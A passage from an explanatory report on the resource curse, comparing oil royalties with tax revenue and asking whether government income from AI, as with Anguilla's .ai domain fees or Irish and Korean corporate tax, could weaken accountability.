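Martínez finds evidence against several innocent explanations for the gap. Mayors might save more of the royalties because oil prices fluctuate, but differences in how much towns spent were too small to account for it. Royalties might have paid for large projects that take years to finish, but services in the oil towns had not improved after seven years. The towns that received royalties might simply have been worse run, but property tax improved services in those towns too.

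Prosecution records suggest misconduct. Higher royalties made it more likely that a national watchdog would prosecute mayors, find them guilty and remove them from office. Higher property tax seemed to make this less likely, though the difference was not statistically significant. The journal version, *Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* (Martinez, 2025), again reports that tax revenue improved public services more than the same amount in royalties.

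Research elsewhere is mixed. Gadenne found that Brazilian towns improved their school buildings and equipment after joining a programme to modernise tax collection, but not after receiving larger transfers. In Norway, however, Borge and co-authors found that extra income from hydroelectric power reduced the efficiency of municipal spending less than other extra income did, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Norwegian municipalities may be run well enough that the source of their money matters little.

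#### Less effort to collect taxes

Windfalls can also reduce how much tax towns collect. Colombia changed how it shares royalties in the early 2010s, giving some municipalities more and others less. Castaneda and co-authors found that municipalities that lost royalties tried harder to collect taxes but did not make up the whole loss. Those that gained royalties collected less tax, so their total income did not change, but they depended less on their residents for it.

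That was good for taxpayers, at least in the short run. The reform also seems to have reduced poverty and improved health and education in places that were allocated more royalties, so Martínez's finding of almost no benefit does not apply to all of Colombia's oil money. Good administration may limit the loss of tax revenue. *Avoiding a natural resource curse?* (2023), a study of 1,078 Colombian municipalities, links more efficient administration to greater effort in collecting taxes. Masi and other co-authors argue that resource income harms national tax systems less when institutions limit the power of the executive.

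### Do people watch tax money more closely?

A town can lose a school whether the mayor steals oil money or tax money, so it isn't obvious why residents should care where the money came from. One possible reason is that a household knows roughly what it paid in taxes but may have no idea what the town received in royalties. Another is that people may be angrier about losing money that was once their own. In Martínez's model, either reason could produce the Colombian results.

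These reasons suggest different solutions. If residents lack information, the government could publish what each town receives. If they care less about money they never held, publishing the figures would do little. It might then be better to pay the oil money to residents and tax some of it back. Alaska pays some of its oil money to residents but has no state income tax.

Experiments can change the source of the money while keeping other things the same. Laura Paler ran one in Indonesia and Lucy Martin ran another in Uganda, and Martínez cites both as evidence that people are more willing to hold a government to account when they pay taxes. But Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues ran six experiments in Ghana and Uganda and found little difference between people's responses to taxes, oil revenue and foreign aid. These results make it harder to assume that people will ignore the misuse of a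 windfall, though they do not rule out an effect of taxation, because a short experiment may not reproduce the resentment of paying tax year after year.

The Colombian evidence about residents is also weaker than the evidence about services. Property tax made protests over local services more likely and royalties made them less likely, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. The extra tax revenue came from a national agency's revaluation, not from improvements in the towns' own tax offices, so Martínez's results do not fit well with the rival explanation that towns learn to manage money better by collecting taxes. Pressure from residents is therefore a plausible explanation, but Martínez could not confirm it.

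### Why some autocrats share their oil money

Oil revenue may free rulers from having to please their citizens, yet some oil-rich autocrats have built generous welfare states. Eibl and Hertog argue in *From Rents to Welfare* that rulers do this when they fear a movement that could win popular support and overthrow the political system. Sharing the money gives ordinary people a reason not to join such a movement.

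Oman is their main case. Sultan Said bin Taimur spent little on his subjects, and in the 1960s the country had only a handful of schools. Rebels in the southern region of Dhofar took up Marxist ideas and gained support from neighbouring South Yemen. In 1970 the sultan's son, Qaboos, overthrew him with British help and began using oil money to build schools, clinics and roads, including in Dhofar. The government had largely defeated the rebels by the end of 1975.

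Equatorial Guinea's rulers faced no comparable movement when the country became a major oil producer in the 1990s. Average income soared, but most people remained poor while President Teodoro Obiang's family grew very rich. In 2017 a Paris court convicted Obiang's son, then vice-president, of embezzlement. Obiang did face threats, including a plot by foreign mercenaries in 2004. But a ruler can counter mercenaries by hiring better guards, while rebels who recruit in villages are harder to defeat by force alone, which gives the ruler a reason to improve life there.

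The two countries differ in many other ways, so Eibl and Hertog also tested their argument on oil-rich states around the world. They estimated how welfare would have developed without a threat and compared this with what happened, much as Masi and Ricciuti did for democracy. Their argument helps explain why the resource curse is a poor guide to how oil states treat their people, since some autocrats have strong reasons to share oil revenue even though nobody can vote them out.

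Welfare of this kind does not make a ruler accountable. Omanis gained schools and clinics, but they could not remove the sultan or decide how the rest of the oil money was spent. They were in a similar position to the armed groups in the Niger Delta, which won payments by making it expensive for the government to ignore them. In Oman the benefits outlasted the rebellion, perhaps because withdrawing services people had come to rely on could have started another one.

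## Would government revenue from AI behave like oil revenue?

So far, government revenue from AI has behaved more like ordinary corporate tax than like oil revenue. Like oil revenue, it comes from a few companies and is hard to predict. But AI companies can move their profits abroad, and governments did not own the source of those profits. The sums are also small for most governments. AI revenue would look much more like oil revenue if AI replaced most paid work, because governments would then have little else to tax.

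### Oil and AI compared

| | Oil | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Can the source move abroad? | No | Profits easily, data centres with difficulty |
| Does it run out? | Yes | No, though a company can lose its lead |
| Who owns it? | Usually the state | Private shareholders |
| How fast does competition erode profits? | Slowly where oil is cheap to produce | Quickly if rivals can match the product |
| How volatile are receipts? | Very | Probably very |
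| How many workers does it need? | Few | Few, and it may replace workers elsewhere |
| How does the money arrive? | Royalties, taxes, shares of production, dividends | Mostly ordinary taxes, with some fees and possible share gains |

Norway can tax oil and gas profits at up to 78% partly because companies can't move the fields abroad. Leahey cites this rate in arguing for an AI tax. AI profits, by contrast, go to whichever company legally owns the model, and a business can transfer ownership to an affiliate without moving any people or machines. Irwin and colleagues warn that multinationals already do this with other digital assets.

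Suppose French customers pay 100 for AI services that cost 40 to supply. If the profit stays in France, a 25% tax raises 15. If an Irish affiliate owns the model and charges the French business a licence fee of 55, France taxes a profit of only 5 and collects 1.25. Ireland, at 15%, collects 8.25.

Data centres are harder to move, so a government could tax their land or electricity. But the chips inside need replacing every few years, and a company that dislikes the tax can install the next ones in another country. An oil field, by contrast, can produce for decades even if the company dislikes the terms.

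Leahey's comparison of AI training with oil extraction fails in one respect, because training a model on a book doesn't use the book up. Norway saves oil revenue for future generations partly because each barrel it sells leaves them one fewer. Collecting AI revenue today doesn't deplete a resource in this way, so saving it needs a different justification, such as the risk that the revenue won't last. Geologists can estimate how much oil is left, but this risk is hard to judge because nobody can estimate how many years a company will stay ahead of its rivals.

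Competition can turn rent into lower prices. If a company charges $10 for work that costs it $2, it makes $8. If a rival offers equally good work for $5, the company has to match that price and makes $3. Customers keep the other $5, and the government can tax it only indirectly, for example if the customers are businesses whose profits rise. Rivals can't copy an oil field with low production costs this way. The most lasting AI profits may therefore go to whoever controls something scarce, such as advanced chips, which is one reason Taiwan and South Korea have gained so much.

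Tax receipts from AI companies are likely to swing because these companies have large fixed costs. A company with revenue of 100 and fixed costs of 80 makes a profit of 20. If revenue falls by 10%, profit halves, and so does the tax on it.

Oil and AI both employ few people relative to the money they make. But AI could reduce employment across the whole economy, while oil leaves most other jobs in place.

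The form of the revenue affects when a government gets paid. A tax on profits raises nothing until a company makes a profit, but a tax on sales can raise revenue even while the company is losing money. Shares produce cash only when the company pays dividends or the government sells them.

### How much governments collect now

No major government appears to publish a figure for all the tax it collects because of AI. The companies that develop the models are probably paying little profit tax. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, on revenue of $17 billion. Tax rules differ from accounting rules, so a reported loss does not prove that a company owes no tax. American companies can also carry tax losses forward to offset up to 80% of taxable income in later years. A company that lost $30 million and then earned $20 million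 would pay tax on only $4 million, so it would owe $0.84 million at the 21% federal rate instead of $4.2 million.

Tax on even large profits would be a small part of federal revenue. If Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue every quarter and 30% of it was taxable profit, it would owe about $4.3 billion a year. The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, so the tax would be less than 0.1% of the total.

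Chip makers became highly profitable sooner than model developers. Nvidia recorded about $11 billion in income tax for the year that ended in January 2025, equal to roughly 0.2% of US federal revenue, although it owed some of that tax to other governments. Governments also tax the wages of people who build AI and the gains of people who invest in it. These taxes may well exceed those on model developers' profits, but governments record them as ordinary income tax.

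### Four places with windfalls

#### Anguilla: fees for web addresses

Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean with about 15,000 people, controls web addresses that end in .ai. For nearly three decades, fees from these addresses rarely exceeded 5% of government revenue, according to UWI Five Islands' *Anguilla strikes digital gold*. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, technology companies rushed to buy them.

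The shares below are based on the Government of Anguilla's *2026 Estimates of Recurrent Revenue, Expenditure & Capital* (2026) and, for the 2023 fees, Anguilla Focus' *ai domain surge brings EC$230m windfall to Anguilla in 2025*. An East Caribbean dollar (EC$) is worth about 37 US cents.

| Year | Fees from .ai addresses | Share of recurrent revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | EC$86.8 million | 21% |
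| 2024 | EC$104.3 million | 22% |
| 2025 (projected) | EC$219.2 million | 39% |
| 2026 (budget) | EC$253.6 million | 43% |

The final figure for 2025 was EC$230 million, or about US$5,700 per resident. The fees brought in another EC$196.8 million in the first half of 2026 (Anguilla Focus' *ai revenue on course to surpass 2025 after half-year total hits EC$196.8m* (2026)).

AI caused nearly all of this growth, but the fees depend on demand for AI-themed addresses, not on whether the companies using them make money. An ABC News interview, *How the tiny Caribbean island of Anguilla has turned the AI boom*, raised the danger that a new fad could force the government to cut programmes. After President Trump renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September 2026, registrations of Slovenian addresses, which end in .si, reportedly jumped from 2,000 in August to 44,000 in September.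 But sales of .ai addresses also rose that month, according to Raw Story's *New numbers from tiny Caribbean island reveal Trump's latest rebrand* (2026).

By the end of August, Anguilla had collected EC$244 million in .ai domain fees for the year. This implies that the fees averaged about EC$24 million a month in July and August, down from EC$33 million a month in the first half. The technology minister nevertheless expects revenue to roughly double in 2027, as versions of the .ai address in other scripts go on sale. The budget assumed growth of 15%.

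Anguilla has used the money to cut taxes, repay debt and build. It removed sales tax from food in late 2024 and reduced the tax further in August 2025; together these cuts cost about EC$61 million in 2026. Public debt fell from EC$332 million to EC$292 million in 2025, according to the Government of Anguilla's *2026 Budget Address* (2025). Planned spending for 2026 is EC$631 million, 44% more than the government expected to spend in 2025, and includes EC$87 million for the airport.

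The budget also planned to take EC$73 million from reserves during the biggest boom in the island's history. The withdrawal may prove unnecessary, because even at the slower pace of July and August, the fees would reach about EC$338 million for the year, EC$85 million more than the budget assumed.

Anguilla's budget counts the fees as ordinary revenue, although Raw Story reported in October that they largely feed a sovereign wealth fund. In July the government was still drafting the law to create a fund, and the IMF was helping to design rules for deposits and withdrawals (Anguilla Focus' *Plans for Anguilla’s first sovereign wealth fund move into law-drafting phase* (2026)). The premier hoped to finish the draft by the end of September. Anguilla cut taxes and raised spending before it had any rule for saving the revenue.

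#### Ireland: tax from a few multinationals

Ireland's corporate tax receipts rose by 17% in 2025 to almost €33 billion (NewsIreland.EU, *Irish corporate tax income surges 17 percent*, 2026). Total tax receipts that year were €137 billion (The Irish Times, *State’s total tax revenue has doubled since 2015*, 2026), so corporate tax made up about 24% of the total.

Most of this money comes from a few foreign groups. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council (2026) calculated that the top ten paid 32% of corporate tax in 2008 and 59% in 2024. *More concentration, more risk* (Cronin, 2026) gives the council's estimate that the top three paid 46% in 2024, or roughly €13 billion. Two of the three, both technology companies, paid almost €11 billion. *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* (Irish Times, 2026) identified those two as Apple and Microsoft, and the third as the drug maker Eli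 Lilly.

AI explains only part of the boom. The same two technology companies had been among the top three payers since 2017, well before ChatGPT, and Apple still makes most of its money from phones and services. Eli Lilly benefits from demand for weight-loss drugs. A new 15% minimum tax rate for large companies could add another €5 billion over 2026 and 2027 whether or not AI succeeds. AI may matter more in future, but Cronin considers the profits from technology companies' heavy AI investment very uncertain.

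In September 2026 Ireland's finance department expected the year's corporation tax receipts to exceed its €35.3 billion projection by a wide margin (The Irish Times' *Ireland’s corporate tax cake gets bigger* (2026)). Receipts that month reached €4.9 billion because multinationals paid early, which also led the department to lower its near-term forecast (McNally's *Corporation tax receipts jump to €4.9bn in September as multinationals pay early* (2026)). Receipts then reached a record €10.8 billion in November, helped by the new minimum rate and strong technology earnings (The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026)). The timing of a few companies' payments can evidently make one month's figures misleading.

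In 2024 Ireland created two savings funds, the Future Ireland Fund for long-term costs such as pensions and health care, and a smaller one for infrastructure, climate and nature projects. But the government plans to save only about 13% of corporate tax receipts from 2026 to 2030. Cronin wants it to save more, because a change in American tax or trade policy could lead companies to move. Irish leaders have also considered borrowing to make the deposits the law requires, as Venezuela did.

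#### Taiwan: cash from a budget surprise

In November 2025 Taiwan began paying NT$10,000, then about US$320, to each citizen and some foreign residents, at a total cost of roughly NT$236 billion. Taxes in 2024 had brought in about NT$528 billion more than the government had budgeted. Opposition parties, which controlled the legislature, pushed for the payments, which the cabinet initially resisted.

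AI added to Taiwan's tax receipts because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and investors' enthusiasm for chip companies increased revenue from a tax on share trading. But other industries and ordinary share trading also added to receipts. Taiwan had made a similar payment of NT$6,000 in 2023 from taxes collected in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT was released.

Each payment needed its own law, so Taiwanese residents have no standing claim like the one in Alaska's dividend formula. The size of the surplus also depends on the forecast. If officials expect revenue of 100 and collect 115, politicians can argue over how to share the surplus of 15. If officials had forecast 115, the government would have the same revenue but no surplus, and would probably have already committed the extra 15 to other programmes.

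#### South Korea: a boom after a slump

South Korea's corporate tax receipts fell by roughly 40%, from about 104 trillion won in 2022 to about 63 trillion in 2024. Memory chip prices had collapsed, and Samsung Electronics paid no corporate tax in 2024 on its 2023 results. Demand from AI data centres then helped turn the slump into a boom. By 2026 South Koreans were debating whether to share the extra receipts with the public. AI drove this windfall more directly than Ireland's, since Samsung and its rival SK Hynix sell large amounts of memory for AI systems.

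By law, South Korea already gives about 40% of most national tax revenue to local governments and education offices automatically. If chip companies paid an extra 20 trillion won in tax, the national government would keep about 12 trillion, enough for a one-time payment of roughly 235,000 won to each of the country's 51 million residents.

Promising that payment every year would be riskier. It would cost 12 trillion won a year, and corporate tax revenue fell by more than three times that amount between 2022 and 2024. A dividend based on average receipts over several years, similar to Alaska's formula, would be easier to sustain. So would a fund that saved money in booms, if politicians did not interfere with it.

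### Would AI revenue cause a resource curse?

The answer depends mainly on whether most people still earn taxable wages. If AI replaces most paid work, governments may still be able to tax what people buy. Irwin and colleagues adopt Korinek and Lockwood's distinction between an economy in which workers earn much less but people still do most of the consuming, and one in which AI also consumes most of the resources. Sales taxes could replace much of the lost revenue only while people remain the main consumers.

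While people earn wages, AI revenue should do little to lower taxes or weaken demands on government in a large economy, because it would have to grow enormously before a government could stop taxing work. It could have these effects sooner in a small economy. Anguilla's tax revenue fell from EC$316 million in 2024 to a budgeted EC$286 million in 2026, while its spending grew. This is evidence that a windfall can replace taxes, but not that it has made Anguilla's government less accountable, since residents still elect it and many were glad of the tax cut.

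If AI replaced most work, sales taxes would give citizens much less influence than wage taxes do now. Suppose a government pays its citizens 100 from AI revenue and gets 20 back through sales taxes. The citizens still pay taxes, but they cost the government 80 overall. They could not pressure it by refusing to work, and refusing to spend would mostly hurt them.

AI tax receipts could fund patronage as easily as oil money does. Wages limit how much support politicians can buy, because most people can live without their favors, but if those wages disappeared, a threat to withhold public money would be far more serious. Equal payments under a published formula would help, because officials would have less choice over who gets paid.

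AI revenue could pay for police and soldiers to repress people, as oil revenue has. But in an economy that still needs workers, a government that frightened skilled people away would lose some of the income it wanted to protect. If AI also replaced police and soldiers, as Drago and Laine expect, repression would need fewer loyal people, so AI could be worse than oil in this respect.

AI revenue could make competition for political office fiercer. Individual politicians would have less to fight over if the government taxed AI companies under a general law than if politicians directly controlled the companies or their shares. While people still earn wages, the size of this effect depends on how much discretion officials have. If most income passed through the government, holding office would be worth far more.

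**Damage to other industries.** Large AI exports could raise a country's exchange rate and hurt its other exporters, as oil exports do. AI companies may also bid up wages and the price of electricity. Governments add to the pressure on other industries when they spend the windfall at home during a boom. Cronin told a conference that Ireland's economy did not need more stimulus (The Irish Times' *Government plans to spend almost 90% of corporate tax windfall, says Ifac* (2026)). If AI had already replaced most workers, fewer people would lose jobs this way, but the country would still become more dependent on one industry.

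**Booms and busts.** While people still work, other taxes cushion a fall in AI revenue. If AI supplies 10% of a government's revenue and AI revenue halves, the government loses 5% of its total revenue. If AI supplies 70%, the government loses 35%, at a time when residents may have no wages to rely on.

**Neglect of education** is a weak explanation even of the oil curse. Governments are also unlikely to neglect education while AI companies and other employers compete for skilled people. If that demand ended, governments would have no financial reason to educate people, though voters might still insist on good schools.

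A region with many data centres might demand a share of the taxes they generate, as Nigeria's oil states do. But if residents cut off the power, a company could often move the work to another site. The region would therefore have less bargaining power than the Niger Delta, and less to gain from violence. This would be true whether or not people still earned wages, although those with no other income might be more willing to fight over what the region received.

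### How to tell whether a government is becoming dependent

For their test in *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine compare the share of government revenue that comes from corporate tax with the share that resource states get from oil or mining.

| Place | Source of revenue | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal government, 2025 | Corporate tax | 9% |
| OECD average, 2022 | Corporate tax | 11.5% |
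| Ireland, 2025 | Corporate tax | 24% |
| Norway | Oil | 30% |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | Mining | 33% |
| Anguilla, 2026 budget | .ai fees | 43% |
| Saudi Arabia | Oil | 75% |

These shares use slightly different definitions of revenue, so small differences mean little. Ireland is much closer to Norway than to the OECD average. But its corporate tax also comes from drug makers, banks and other businesses, and most of its revenue comes from people who work and spend. A government can therefore have a high corporate-tax share without depending on AI revenue.

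The test can also miss dependence on AI. If a government used AI taxes to pay its citizens and then taxed their spending, some of the AI money would be counted as revenue twice, the second time as sales tax. A government that relied on gains from AI shares might collect hardly any corporate tax. A better measure would be how much revenue the government would lose if AI profits disappeared, including taxes paid by employees, investors and suppliers.

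One way to measure this is to calculate the budget balance without .ai fees, as Norway does without oil revenue in its non-oil deficit. Anguilla's everyday revenue without the fees exceeded its everyday spending by about EC$68 million in 2024. The government projected that this surplus would shrink to EC$28 million in 2025, and it budgeted for a deficit of EC$55 million in 2026. Anguilla's other revenue would then no longer cover its ordinary services, let alone its new airport.

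Fees from .ai addresses and reserves would have to cover about 45% of Anguilla's planned spending in 2026, including construction. Norway's fund covers about 21% of spending outside the petroleum sector. The fund's savings can support that spending for as long as they earn enough, while Anguilla depends on selling and renewing web addresses every year.

A government that relies on a few companies for tax may hesitate to regulate them or tax them more, even if its overall revenue looks diverse. If three corporate groups still pay 46% of Ireland's corporate tax, for example, they supply about 11% of all its tax revenue.

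In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in back taxes from Apple, so the Irish government had to choose between taking the money and defending the tax system that had attracted multinationals. It chose to defend the tax system and joined Apple in fighting the order. It received the money only after losing in the European Union's highest court in 2024.
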